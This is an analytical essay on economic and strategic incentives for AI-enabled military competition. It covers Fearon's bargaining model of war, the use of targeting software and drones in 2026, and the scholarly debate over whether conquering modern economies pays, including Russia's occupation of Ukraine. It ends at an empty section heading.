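# Incentives for states and firms to engage in AI-enabled military competition

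## What it means to gain from war or from an arms race

Military competition in artificial intelligence is the contest between states to build AI-enabled armed forces, which use AI to find targets, plan operations, or steer drones and other uncrewed weapons. The United States, Israel, Russia and Ukraine have all used such forces in combat. Private companies supply much of the software.

Arguments about AI-enabled military competition tend to rely on one of three claims: that modern production has made war unprofitable, that AI could make it profitable again, or that companies selling AI to armed forces profit from war or the fear of it, whatever happens to everyone else. All three could be true at once, because "gain" means something different in each. For example, a country can lose from a war that keeps its president in office and brings its missile makers more orders. So it helps to specify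 first what the gain would come from and who might receive it.

### Conquest, coercion and arming

Conquest means taking territory, property or people by force. Coercion means using threats or limited harm to make another state change what it does. *Blood and robots* (Gartzke, 2019), an article on how drones affect political violence, illustrates the difference with a mugging. A mugger who demands your money is coercing you, even if he hurts you, because you still decide whether to hand it over. If he knocks you out and takes the money himself, he is using conquest instead.

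An army can seize land, mines and machinery, but not another country's trade rules or choice of allies, so a state that wants to change those has to coerce the government that sets them. Gartzke sees signs that governments have moved from conquest towards coercion as their economies modernised, and notes that disputes over territory tend to be more violent.

A state can also gain from coercion without fighting. Thoenig (2024), in *Trade in the shadow of war*, modeled trade between countries that might fight each other and simulated policies such as Ukraine joining the EU. The chance of war in these simulations was usually tiny, but the concessions countries made to keep it tiny could be large. Thoenig does not treat the estimates as definitive. Still, a country that receives such concessions gains from the threat of war, and we would overlook that gain if we counted only actual wars.

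States also build weapons without going to war, usually for deterrence, which means preventing an attack by making the attacker's expected losses exceed its expected gains. The same weapons can back up a threat, so they rarely reassure neighbours. They also have an opportunity cost, which is the civilian goods that the same labour and capital would have produced. Rival states that build up weapons in response to one another are in an arms competition, whether or not they ever fight.

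A country as a whole gains only if its winnings exceed what its people lose in lives, money and output. Its leaders, however, may enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) lists this as a standard explanation for why wars keep happening despite the losses they cause. He calls it very important in practice but sets it aside to study states that act as single decision-makers.

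A firm's gains and losses are different again, because its revenue is mostly someone else's expense. The Iran war, which began with American and Israeli strikes on February 28, 2026, had cost the Pentagon at least $47.1 billion by mid-October, according to El Cronista's *A $4 million missile to stop a $35,000 drone*. About $29 billion of that is for replacing munitions, a cost to taxpayers that manufacturers receive as sales revenue.

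### The bargaining model of war

Fearon's article is the usual starting point for thinking about when war makes sense. It addresses why two sides fight even though both know beforehand that war will bring them losses.

In a simple model, two states, A and B, dispute something worth 1 in total, such as a province, and A's share of it can be anything from 0 to 1. If they fight, A wins with probability p, and the winner takes everything. Fighting also makes A worse off by a and B worse off by b, in the same units as the stake. On average, war is worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B.

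If they instead split the stake peacefully, A gets x and B gets 1 − x. A does better than it would by fighting if x is more than p − a. B does better if 1 − x is more than 1 − p − b, which is the same as x being less than p + b. Both sides therefore prefer any split that gives A between p − a and p + b to war. These splits make up the bargaining range, which has a width of a + b, the total cost of the war.

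If p, A's chance of winning, is 0.6 and each side loses 0.1 by fighting, war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B. Any deal that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is therefore better for both. Together they would have 0.8 after a war and 1 under peace, so avoiding war gives them an extra 0.2 to share.

The costs here are relative to how much a state values the prize. A war that kills few people can still have a high a if A doesn't much want what it would win. A low a can mean that war would do A little harm, or that A has strong resolve, meaning it is willing to accept heavy losses for what is in dispute.

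The same example covers conquest, coercion and arming. Suppose A currently holds 0.4 and B holds 0.6. War would leave A with 0.5 on average, so A would gain from fighting. War would leave B with only 0.3, so B should prefer to concede somewhere between 0.1 and 0.3 under the threat of war. Such coercion would leave A with 0.5 to 0.7, at least as much as conquest would, without any deaths. Many arguments that war is profitable consider only A's gain from fighting and leave out this alternative.

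Suppose next that A buys weapons that raise its chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.7. The bargaining range moves up to between 0.6 and 0.8. A can hope for a deal that is 0.1 better, so the weapons are worth buying if they cost less than that. If B then buys weapons that push A's chance of winning back to 0.6, the range returns to where it started, but both have paid for weapons.

The result rests on three fairly weak assumptions. There must be one true probability of victory, even if the two sides disagree about what it is. Leaders must not enjoy gambling with everything they have, though Fearon allows that Hitler may be an exception. And the two sides must be able to divide what they are fighting over. A throne is hard to divide, but states can usually compensate each other with something else. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying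 Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Powell (2006) argues that indivisible stakes are part of the problem of keeping promises, not a separate cause of war.

The assumption that each state acts as one person is harder to defend. Suppose that A's leader bears only a tenth of A's costs. The least that leader will accept rises from 0.5 to 0.59, so the range of settlements both sides would accept shrinks but still runs from 0.59 to 0.7. It would close only if the leader also gained something from the fighting itself, apart from any share of the prize, that outweighed the leader's own costs and B's combined. Selfish leaders make war more likely in this model, but a leader's ability to avoid most of the costs isn't enough to explain war.

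### Why war needs a special cause

A state can gain from a war and still be making a mistake, because some deal would have left it better off. Most wars end in a settlement, so an explanation of war has to show why the two sides could not agree to one before fighting. Fearon finds two explanations that hold up for rational states. Greed does not explain the failure to agree, and the absence of a world government does so only if someone can say exactly how it blocks a deal.

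Private information can prevent a settlement, because each side knows things about its own strength or resolve that the other does not. For example, A and B might dispute a prize worth 1, with war costing each side 0.1. If A believes it would win with probability 0.8 and B believes it would win with probability 0.6, A will refuse anything below 0.7 and B will refuse anything below 0.5. These minimums add up to 1.2, so no division of the prize can satisfy both.

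This explanation is incomplete, because two rational governments with conflicting estimates should share what they know, but each has a reason to mislead the other. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan. Japan's chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance of winning if it attacked at once. The Japanese had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and they knew how much their own army had improved in a decade. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims of strength, and revealing Japan's war plan to them would have made it much less effective. Russia therefore kept refusing to make concessions, believing it was the stronger side.

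States can also fight when they agree on each side's chance of winning. Suppose that A knows p is 0.6, but does not know whether war would cost B 0.1 or 0.3, and gives the higher figure a 60 percent chance. B would accept a demand for 0.7 in either case. It would accept a demand for 0.9 if its cost is 0.3, but would fight if its cost is 0.1, and war would give A a return of 0.5. Demanding 0.9 therefore gives A an average return of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.74, which is more than 0.7. A rational A makes the bigger demand and accepts a 40 percent risk of war. Asking B what war would cost it would not help, because B would say 0.1 either way to get the smaller demand.

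A similar case occurred in July 1914, when Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats or military measures against Serbia. He meant it, but Berlin discounted the warning because Russia would have said the same thing if it were bluffing, and the German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg."

States can easily bluff with words, so they look for signals that a bluffer would be unwilling to send. Fearon's list of these includes mobilising troops, signing alliances and building weapons, so part of what a state gains by arming is credibility. If such signals fail, fighting provides the information, but does terrible harm. Gartzke points out that combatants learn from battle who is likely to win, and that few wars continue until one side is helpless.

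Fearon's other answer is the commitment problem, in which a deal fails, even if neither side has secrets, because one side cannot trust the other to keep it. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but who would both rather live in peace than face each other in a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can make a promise that the other should believe.

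In the worked example, suppose A wins with probability 0.75 if it strikes first, but only 0.45 if B does. A now needs at least 0.65 to accept peace, and B will leave A no more than 0.55. Many deals would still be better for both sides than war, but each leaves at least one side tempted to attack. In general, this happens when the advantage of striking first (here 0.3) exceeds the combined cost of war (here 0.2).

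Fearon doubts that the pure version has caused many wars. Even in 1914, leaders who held extreme views about the value of striking first did not reason this way. He thinks it more likely that first-strike advantages narrow the bargaining range and make every other problem worse. He also thinks preventive war, which a state starts now because it expects to be weaker later, is more common. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both of Fearon's mechanisms to a race for superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, and rates commitment problems as the greater danger.

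### What AI does in armed forces in 2026

Much of the AI that armed forces use in 2026 is software for finding targets. The best-known example is Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017. Google worked on the project early but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, replaced it.

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the US military uses Maven to find and attack targets. The software combines feeds from drones, satellites, radar and other sources. The US command for the Middle East had 179 such sources in 2024. Image-recognition models draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. An operator picks a target, compares the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and orders the attack from the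 same screen. In US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the invasion of Iraq.

The Iran war was Maven's big test. CSIS credits the system with helping the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes Pentagon officials who gave a figure of 13,000 targets in 38 days and said that the number of users had doubled since January to over 100,000. Those officials are promoting the system, and their target counts measure speed. But the April ceasefire collapsed in July, and in November the United States was still blockading Iranian ports with no deal to end the war.

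NATO has its own version of Maven, which it declared fully operational in June 2026. Germany and France have not adopted Maven for their national forces. TVN24's *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia*, a Polish report drawing on Reuters, describes European worries about depending on an American company.

Lattice, command software made by the American defence company Anduril, puts sensors, weapons and applications on one network, so that a unit can use information from any of them. The US Army is building its new command system on Lattice, under a contract worth up to $1.8 billion over five years. Military Times' *Anduril awarded contract to expand US Army's next-gen battlefield command system* (2026) puts the first award at $162.8 million. The technology still needs work. DefenseScoop's *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* (2026) reports that at a July test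 in the Mojave Desert, the hardware handled the heat so badly that soldiers cooled it with T-shirts soaked in ice water, and some of their new drones weren't yet on the network.

Cheap one-way drones, which crash into their targets and explode, have most visibly changed the costs of attack and defense. The United States first used its LUCAS drone in combat in February 2026, against Iran. Its designers had reverse-engineered it from Iran's Shahed-136, according to *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone* (Simkins, 2026). A LUCAS costs about $35,000, while a reusable MQ-9 Reaper drone costs $20 million to $40 million, according to VietNamNet's *Iran bắn rơi máy bay không người lái LUCAS của Mỹ*. America's Gulf allies have fired hundreds of Patriot missiles, which cost roughly $4 million each, at Shaheds that cost $20,000 to $50,000.

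A drone needs AI when its target moves or when jamming cuts the link to its pilot, but not to fly to fixed coordinates. Kirichenko (2025), writing about Ukraine, reports that software to guide a drone over the last stretch to its target can cost as little as $25, and that AI has raised the hit rate of small piloted drones from 30–50 percent to around 80 percent. Not every kit performs this well. Large numbers of poorly trained do-it-yourself versions reached the front in 2024 and soon failed.

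Language models, the technology behind chatbots, are the most recent addition. Within Maven, staff use them to query the data in plain English, look for patterns across thousands of detections and draft possible courses of action. Anthropic's Claude was the first model used for this. Anthropic then refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026) reported that in May 2026 eight other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, agreed to put their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks "for lawful operational use."

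Any of these tools could change the values in Fearon's model. Faster targeting might raise p. A $35,000 drone lowers the attacker's cost and, if the defender responds with Patriot missiles, raises the defender's. Secret software makes an opponent's strength harder to judge, which matters for threats and deterrence. These effects don't settle whether war is worthwhile when a deal would nearly always be better, whether arming is worthwhile if the rival also arms, or whether any gains go to the country, its leaders, or the firms that sold the weapons.

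## The argument that conquering a modern economy does not pay

In the bargaining model, a province is worth the same to state A whether B hands it over or A's army seizes it. Many economists and political scientists think this is wrong for a modern economy. In their view, much of the value disappears when an outsider takes over by force, so a state can win a war of conquest and still end up poorer.

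In the earlier example, A held 0.4 of the province and could expect 0.5 from a war, with a 0.6 chance of winning and a cost of 0.1. If B's part of the province loses half its value when A captures it, victory leaves A with 0.4 + 0.3, or 0.7. War is then worth 0.6 × 0.7 − 0.1, or 0.32, which is less than the 0.4 A keeps in peace. B also has less reason to give in to threats, because A would lose by carrying them out. With these numbers, A gains from war only if more than about 72 percent of the captured value survives. Estimates of the actual share range from over half to below zero.

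### Angell on credit and confiscation

Angell (1909) made the best-known version of this argument in *The Great Illusion*, while Britain and Germany were competing to build battleships. Politicians in both countries assumed that a nation's prosperity depended on its armed strength, and that Germany would grow richer if it could seize British colonies or trade. Angell, a British writer, thought this belief applied to an older kind of economy. He accepted that the Romans had gained slaves by conquest and that the Normans had gained land, but he limited his claim to rich, settled countries with developed banking.

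The argument starts from the division of labour. A miner and a farmer each rely on the other to deliver, and credit is the expectation that both will. By 1909 banks had extended this reliance across borders, so that a panic in New York could push up interest rates in London. A conqueror can confiscate property, but this destroys the trust that gives most of the property its value, and the conqueror's own banks and merchants depend on the same trust. If the conqueror respects property instead, the inhabitants still own everything and it gains nothing. Angell wrote that Londoners would be no richer if London annexed the county of Hertford.

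Angell illustrated the effects of confiscation by imagining a German army looting the Bank of England. Every other British bank relied on it, so all of them would face a run and stop paying. Foreigners' bills payable in London would become worthless. Angell thought German trade would lose many pounds for every pound the army took, and that German financiers would press their government to repair the damage.

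Angell used Alsace-Lorraine, which Germany had taken from France in 1871, to illustrate respect for property. A critic in the *Daily Mail* valued the province at $330 million and estimated it would have brought France $40 million a year in taxes. Angell replied that its inhabitants still owned it and that it paid the German imperial treasury only about $5.6 million, the same rate per head as Prussia.

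Investors seemed to agree that a modern country's wealth was safe from invaders. Belgium's 3 percent bonds traded at 96 and Germany's at 82, although Belgium could not match the German army. But bond prices also depend on a government's finances, and Angell admitted that small states benefited from spending less on arms.

A bigger weakness of the Alsace example is that Germany taxed the province like its other states because it had chosen to make Alsace part of the country. Nothing in the banking system would have stopped a harsher government from taxing Alsace more heavily. Angell also measured gain by the wellbeing of the ordinary citizen, but a government that wants steel and shells for its next campaign may consider itself better off even if its citizens are not.

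*The Economics of War and Conquest* (Jones, 1915) made a more modest claim that avoids these problems. It accepted that conquest could bring some economic gain, but argued that the expected gain was considerably less than the cost of the war.

Angell's preface of October 1913 describes his argument as "not that war is impossible, but that it is futile". He is nevertheless remembered for announcing, shortly before the First World War, that war had become impossible. Alex de Waal corrects this mistake in the World Peace Foundation's *The Great Illusion 114 Years On*, describing Angell's thesis as a claim that war was irrational and that naive beliefs about power drove it. Angell expected the danger to last until people gave up those beliefs. They had not done so by 1914, so the outbreak of war doesn't refute him.

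The First World War does count against some of Angell's hopes. He quoted a French writer who thought financial ties were a main reason France and Germany had not fought over Morocco a few years earlier. Those ties did not prevent war in 1914, and German financiers did not end it during the next four years.

### Wealth that people carry in their heads

By the end of the Cold War, much of the richest countries' income came from skilled work, so newer versions of the argument relied less on credit and more on human capital (people's skills and knowledge). *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest* (Brooks 1999) reviews these arguments by Carl Kaysen, Richard Rosecrance, Stephen Van Evera and other scholars.

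Kaysen and several others reasoned that when an economy's wealth depends on what people know, those people can withhold it. A conqueror can seize a wheat field, but an engineer who hates the occupation may work slowly or badly. Rosecrance added that such people can leave, and the most skilled often find it easiest to travel. Owners can move money even faster. When Iraq seized Kuwait in August 1990, its forces searched the computers in Kuwait City and found that the bank deposits had already been transferred electronically.

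Van Evera argues that an occupier cannot police a high-technology society without wrecking the economy it came to exploit. Workers in such an economy depend on information, so they need a free press, foreign travel, personal computers and photocopiers. The occupier has to restrict all of these because they also spread subversive ideas. Policing a society of smokestack industries did much less economic damage.

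Brooks doubts that these arguments are enough. A conqueror who strikes quickly and closes the borders can keep most people from leaving, and workers have not always resisted in the past. He therefore looks for reasons conquest would disappoint even if nobody resisted.

### Brooks's four changes in production

Brooks bases his argument on four changes: the growth of knowledge-based economies, the spread of production across borders, alliances between firms, and easier foreign investment.

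As economies depend more on knowledge, their wealth becomes harder to carry away. A conqueror could ship an industrial country's machinery home, but many modern machines are worth much less without the people trained to run them. The Soviet Union moved German scientists east after 1945, but no conqueror could move a whole skilled workforce without destroying what made it productive.

New products also need investors, who hold back where a ruler might confiscate the returns. The economist Mancur Olson called an outside invader a "roving bandit", who has little reason to protect property because he neither expects to stay nor answers to anyone in the territory. The conqueror could provide the capital itself, but would then have less to invest at home.

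Supervision also damages the conquered economy. An overseer can easily check how much coal a miner has dug, but not whether a researcher is shirking or thinking about a hard problem. An occupier will therefore monitor workers like researchers more closely, and Brooks cites research on firms and states that links central control to less innovation. The loss grows each year as the economy falls behind.

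When production is spread across borders, an invading army may capture only part of an industry. Brooks imagines a country that makes transmissions for cars whose engines, body panels and suspensions come from elsewhere. A conqueror would have to make or buy the missing parts to build cars. It could try to sell the transmissions instead, but most foreign carmakers would look for a supplier that was not at risk from counterattacks and sanctions. The conqueror also could not count on the profits of a captured multinational, because the company could redirect them to a regional headquarters abroad.

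Conquest can pay, as Brooks partly acknowledges, if the captured plant makes something important that is hard to get elsewhere. The conqueror can then charge a high price until customers find another source. Taiwan's advanced chip factories are the obvious example today, although they depend on foreign machines and designs.

Alliances between firms divide up technology in a similar way. According to a study that Brooks cites, firms in information technology and biotechnology formed an average of 6.5 new alliances a year in the early 1970s and 271 a year in the mid-1980s. In 1992, IBM, Siemens and Toshiba agreed to share the cost of developing a new chip. An invader who captures one partner gets only part of the technology, and the other partners can stop cooperating. The invader may also bomb a laboratory that its own firms depend on.

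Foreign investment reduces the appeal of conquest because it offers most of the same benefits without a war. By 1989, American companies owned a quarter of Canada's 500 largest corporations, and Brooks thought this helped explain why the United States was entirely unwilling to conquer Canada. But *Russia's Costly Conquest in Ukraine* (Kosenko and Liberman, 2025) lists Canada among possible future conquests because President Trump had speculated about seizing it, which suggests that owning a country's firms does not remove the political attraction of owning its territory.

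Brooks does not consider any one of these mechanisms decisive, and he limits his conclusion to the most advanced economies. He expects conquest to still bring in something, but less than it once did. His case is largely deductive, because no state had conquered such an economy since 1945.

### Liberman's evidence that conquest has paid

Peter Liberman's book *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) is the main challenge to this line of thought. *The Spoils of Conquest* (Liberman 1993) had already argued that ruthless invaders can exploit an industrial society by repressing opposition and forcing the population to collaborate. The book argues that modernisation makes this easier, because a richer country has more to take and invaders can tell people who do not grow their own food to work or starve. Unlike Van Evera, Liberman thinks that information technology such as miniature microphones, video cameras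 and computer databases helps the police more than it helps dissidents.

The book examines five occupations: Belgium and Luxembourg under Germany in the First World War, the Ruhr and Rhineland in 1923–24, Japan's empire from 1910 to 1945, western Europe under the Nazis, and eastern Europe under the Soviet Union. Liberman finds that conquest did not bring significant rewards in Belgium or in the first phase of the Ruhr occupation, and he attributes both failures to occupiers who were not ruthless enough.

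Nazi-occupied France is the clearest case of large-scale extraction. Between 1940 and 1944 its government paid Germany one of the largest international transfers on record, a kind of tribute that Angell had called economically impossible. *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2006) estimates that the burden was equivalent to a 16 percent cut in French consumption for twenty years.

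Liberman concludes that, as a conservative estimate, a conquered country is worth half as much economically as a committed ally. The economist Paul Krugman sees less gain in the Nazi conquests. Germany occupied countries whose combined prewar GDP was about twice its own, yet they seem to have paid for only about 30 percent of its war effort. If Germans paid for the other 70 percent, each unit of prewar output in the occupied countries contributed about a fifth as much as a unit of output in Germany. Liberman's figure may be higher partly because he studied industrial societies, while Krugman's comparison covers a wider range of countries. Krugman also notes that many of the occupied economies collapsed under the burden.

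These estimates cover only what the conqueror took. Liberman deliberately leaves out the costs of fighting and sanctions, and the strategic value of the land. He accepts that conquest usually does not pay once the fighting and the reactions of rival states are included, which is close to what Jones had concluded in 1915. Those reactions can be very expensive. Times Higher Education's *Vassals can be good for you*, a sceptical review of Liberman's book, cites Japan's expansion into Southeast Asia, which brought it into conflict with the much stronger United States, and Soviet control of eastern Europe, which led to NATO and a costly arms race.

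Brooks accepts Liberman's finding that popular resistance cannot be taken for granted, but thinks the choice of cases favours the conqueror. A case entered the sample only if the invader won and then controlled the country well enough to try to extract something. A population that would fight hard against an invasion would probably also be hard to rule afterwards. France fell quickly in 1940 and was then relatively easy to occupy. Britain held out, so we don't know how much the Nazis could have taken from it.

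This is a good reason not to apply Liberman's results to every industrial country, but it is less reassuring for countries that look easy to conquer. Aggressors also choose their targets, and they are likely to choose countries that resemble France more than Britain.

Brooks's other objection concerns the Soviet Union, the only one of the five cases that continued after the Second World War. Liberman shows that the Soviets removed a great deal from East Germany in the first years but got little from their other new satellites. Later the Soviet Union subsidized its eastern European allies. A RAND study put the cost of the Soviet empire at up to 3 percent of Soviet national output in 1980. Eastern Europe accounted for 64 percent of that, or about 1.9 percent of output. As late as 1988, a report shocked the Soviet premier by estimating the subsidy to these allies at $17 billion a year.

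Liberman replies that these allies spent more on their own armed forces than they received in subsidies, so Moscow still gained overall. Brooks doubts that the armies of Czechoslovakia, Hungary or Poland would have been much use to Moscow, which had sent tanks into the first two countries and pushed Poland into martial law. The disagreement depends on how much a reluctant ally's army is worth, which neither of them can measure. On the narrower question of money, the evidence in Brooks's article supports his position.

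### Russia's occupation of Ukrainian territory

Russia holds about a fifth of Ukraine, including Crimea, which it annexed in 2014, and most of the Donetsk, Luhansk, Zaporizhzhia and Kherson regions, which it claimed to annex in 2022. Kosenko and Liberman conclude that Russia has probably gained very little from these conquests, although Liberman had previously argued that ruthless occupiers profit.

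The main problem is that most of the people are gone. Kosenko and Liberman estimate that at most 5 million Ukrainians remain in the five regions under Russian occupation, down from 11.4 million before 2014. Those who stayed tend to be older, less educated and in worse health. *Russia in the Occupied Territories of Ukraine* (2024), published by the German research institute SWP, estimates that the population of the occupied areas outside Crimea fell from about 6.4 million in January 2022 to 3.5 million.

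The fighting also destroyed much of what they had worked with. It destroyed over 90 percent of the buildings in Mariupol, a port city that had more than 500,000 residents. Kosenko and Liberman put the 2024 output of Russian-held Donetsk at about $3 billion, less than a fifth of what a similar share of the region produced in its last year under Ukraine. Coal output there was 2.9 million tons in 2022, compared with 37.8 million across the region in 2013.

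Russia now pays to keep these four regions running. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Federal secrets* (2023) reports that they were due to receive 483 billion roubles (€4.9 billion) from the federal budget in 2023, and that such subsidies made up more than 90 percent of their budgets. *'Systemic Degradation'* (Benson, 2026) reports record subsidies for 2026, including 78 billion roubles (about $1 billion) for Donetsk. Russia would have to take about a third of what Russian-held Donetsk produced in 2024 to recover that sum alone.

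Russia also funds a reconstruction programme, which SWP puts at about 1 trillion roubles (€10.8 billion) a year. A large part of the programme is secret, so much of the money may be being spent on fortifications. Reuters' *Welcome to 'New Russia'* (2026) found that Russia had allocated $11.8 billion to the four regions for 2024–26 under a programme of priority development projects, almost three times as much as about 20 other Russian regions received together. These totals cover different programmes and may overlap, so they can't simply be added together.

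The trend is not entirely upward. The New Times reports a cut of 32.4 billion roubles to one restoration project in 2026, but The Moscow Times (2025) reported at least 60 billion roubles in additional subsidies for the same year. RUSI's *Russia's Finances Beyond War* forecasts that Russian support will continue until at least 2030.

The visible income is tiny by comparison. According to customs data obtained by Reuters, coal exports from the occupied regions were worth $13.2 million between March 2022 and March 2025. That is about $26 a ton, well below world prices, so the declared value may be too low. The figure also excludes coal used in Russia. But Russia has spent about $425 million on railways in the occupied territories since 2023. Benson reports that coal mines in Luhansk were close to shutting down in November 2025. The sale of rights to a gold mine in Luhansk, one of the largest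 asset sales so far, raised $9.7 million.

Estimates of the value of underground resources are much larger. Ukraine's economy minister valued the minerals in occupied territory at about $350 billion, according to Tunik-Fryz (2025), in *Russia has seized US$350 billion worth of Ukrainian mineral resources*. That figure is the value of the deposits, but a conqueror gains only the resource rent, which is their value minus the cost of extraction. Kosenko and Liberman dismiss a separate claim of $11.9 trillion for the coal alone as grossly exaggerated.

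Karolina Hird of the Institute for the Study of War told Reuters that the region's resources could eventually make the occupation profitable. Russia seems to be preparing for this. Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Russia Rebuilding Occupied Ukraine for Extraction* describes spending that appears to favour transport and mining over civilian recovery. But the railways also carry ammunition to the front, so building them is weak evidence that Russia expects a commercial return.

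Even a profitable occupation would have to recoup the cost of the war. Kosenko and Liberman put Russia's direct military spending at more than $200 billion by early 2025, with at least another $136 billion in export earnings lost to oil sanctions. A study by David Henderson and Ryan Sullivan, reported by Khomenko in the Ukrainian outlet United24 Media, estimates the total cost to Russia at $2.5 trillion, more than the country's annual GDP. The estimate includes casualties, so it depends heavily on the monetary value assigned to a soldier's life. Russia Matters, a Harvard project, also warns that it is hard to separate the war's effect on Russia's economy from other influences on GDP. Even if Russia could extract all the $350 billion in minerals at no cost, it would recover only 14 percent of Henderson and Sullivan's estimate.

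Some Russians still benefit from the occupation. The Insider, an investigative outlet, found that two developers had received loans of about 19 billion and 18.4 billion roubles to build housing in Mariupol. The loans don't prove that the developers profited, but they show how a conquest that drains the national budget can still bring business to particular firms. The government can also afford to keep losing money. The economist Tatiana Mikhailova told Benson that the subsidies would not break the federal budget because the regions' population is small, although the war effort as a whole would lower living standards across Russia.

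Russia's losses are hard to reconcile with Liberman's original thesis, because the occupation has been ruthless. Kosenko and Liberman describe torture, kidnapping and arbitrary killing. SWP reports that the authorities deny wages, pensions and medical care to people without Russian passports, which resembles the "work or starve" tactics that Liberman expected to succeed. Repression may have silenced many of the people who remained, but Russia could not use it to tax those who had left or to rebuild the factories.

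Because Russia took Crimea in 2014 with very little violence, the case helps separate the cost of occupation from the damage caused by fighting. Crimea's population has since fallen by 17 percent and its economy by about 16 percent. Most of the economy survived, but it did not pay for itself. Crimea needed more than $10 billion in construction subsidies in the first five years, while sanctions kept most international companies away.

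This evidence is a weak test of Brooks's ideas about advanced economies, because Donetsk and Luhansk were known for coal and steel, the kind of production that he and Van Evera thought was easier to exploit. Russia has failed to profit from them for more basic reasons, mainly flight, destruction and sanctions.

### Which premises depend on human workers

Several of the arguments that conquest does not pay assume that production needs people. Rosecrance said that skilled workers can flee, and Kaysen expected them to do their jobs badly. Brooks argued that researchers are difficult to supervise and that some machines are useless without trained operators. Kosenko and Liberman think too few people remain in occupied Ukraine to contribute much to Russia's economy, even if all of them cooperated. Automation would weaken these obstacles if the conqueror could capture the machines in working order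 and run them itself.

Other obstacles would remain in a fully automated economy. Looting a bank would still damage the credit that the looter's own trade depends on. A captured factory would still need parts from abroad, and its customers could turn to other suppliers. Investors would still fear confiscation, and buying foreign companies would still be an alternative to seizing them. Bombardment can ruin a factory whether or not anyone works there. Conquest would also still bring losses from fighting and provoke opposing alliances and sanctions.

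AI's effect on innovation in a conquered economy is harder to judge. Van Evera's and Brooks's concerns about censorship and supervision apply to human inventors, but innovation also needs investment and foreign partners, which a conqueror can lose even if AI does the inventing.

The cost of supporting civilians depends on how many people live in a territory, not on how many work. Russia's Social Fund paid more than 204 billion roubles in pensions and other benefits to 2.5 million people in the four newly annexed regions in 2023, according to SWP. Automation would not eliminate this cost and could increase it by leaving more residents without wages.

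## How productivity changes the price of conquest

Most of the obstacles Brooks described would not protect an oil field. The oil stays where it is, foreign engineers can pump it, and a guard can easily check whether they are working. If human capital were the main reason conquest stopped being profitable, strong states should still be taking oil from weak ones. They rarely do, even though some of the largest reserves belong to small countries that could not defend them alone.

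The political scientists Coe and Markowitz (2021) look for the explanation in the conqueror's economy instead of the victim's. In their theory, a productive country has more valuable uses for its people and machines than war, even when conquered territory would be easy to exploit.

### The cost formula

In the theory, productivity is the value that a unit of labour or capital produces in the civilian economy, and military prowess is the military power it produces in the armed forces. Both usually rise as technology improves, but they have opposite effects on the cost of conquest. Higher productivity raises the opportunity cost of every soldier, truck or computer sent to war, while higher prowess reduces the number needed.

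Suppose seizing and holding an oil field takes 1 million units of military power. If each soldier supplies 10 units, the conqueror needs 100,000 soldiers. Each would have produced $100,000 a year in a civilian job, so the conquest costs $10 billion a year in lost output. If the field yields $12 billion a year in resource rent, the conqueror gains a net $2 billion a year.

In general, the cost of conquest is F × y / m, where F is the force required, y is productivity and m is military prowess. Dividing F by m gives the number of workers or machines needed, and multiplying by y gives the output they would otherwise have produced. If y and m both double, the conqueror needs half as many workers or machines but gives up twice as much output for each, so the cost stays the same. For a given F, the cost falls only if m grows faster than y.

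A country can become better able to afford conquest while losing its reason to attempt it. With N workers, its income is N × y, so the conquest takes up F / (m × N) of that income, and productivity cancels out. Any rise in prowess therefore makes the war easier to pay for, but if productivity rises faster than prowess, the war becomes a worse use of the money.

Which effect is larger depends on the kind of innovation that countries invest in. Coe and Markowitz document that most of this investment has gone into civilian innovations since at least 1950, and they conclude that rising productivity should have made conquest less profitable. But investment is indirect evidence, because a dollar of research may achieve more in one field than in another, and armies use many civilian inventions.

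### The Persian Gulf as a test

Coe and Markowitz tested the theory on the Persian Gulf's oil and gas, which are among the most tempting targets for conquest. They chose two hypothetical conquerors with very different levels of productivity: the United States in 2003 and Iraq in 1990.

For the United States, the conquest would have cost at least $198 billion a year and brought in $82 billion, a loss of at least $116 billion. For Iraq, it would have brought in $159 billion a year, about a third more than it cost, so Iraq's costs would have been around $120 billion and its profit about $40 billion.

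Neither country fought the war in question, so Coe and Markowitz used cost analyses of comparable wars to calculate bounds on the profit. Bounds are enough because the theory depends only on whether gains exceed costs. If the lowest plausible cost to the United States is higher than the gains, conquest would not pay, whatever the true cost. For Iraq, a claim that conquest would pay is safe only if it holds even when costs are assumed to be high and gains low.

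The American result looks solid. The minimum cost is 2.4 times the gains, so only a large error in the cost estimate would change the result. Even if the United States had gained as much as Iraq, $159 billion a year, it would still have lost at least $39 billion.

Iraq's profit is much more fragile. With gains of only $82 billion, Iraq would have lost about $38 billion a year. Iraq would also have had to keep the fields to profit every year. When it actually seized Kuwait, an American-led coalition drove it out within seven months, and the retreating Iraqis set the oil wells on fire.

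It is also hard to tell how much of the difference between the two countries comes from productivity. In the formula, productivity affects only the cost. But Iraq's estimated gains were almost twice America's, a bigger gap than the one between the two costs, $198 billion and $120 billion. Distance matters too, because an American army would have had to cross an ocean, while an Iraqi one could drive over the border. The test is strong evidence that seizing the Gulf would not have been profitable for the United States, but weaker evidence that productivity is the reason.

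Liberman counted what conquerors extracted from occupied territory but not what they spent on fighting. Coe and Markowitz compare the two and find that a rich country spends much more than it gains, even when it seizes oil.

### Civilian and military spending on AI

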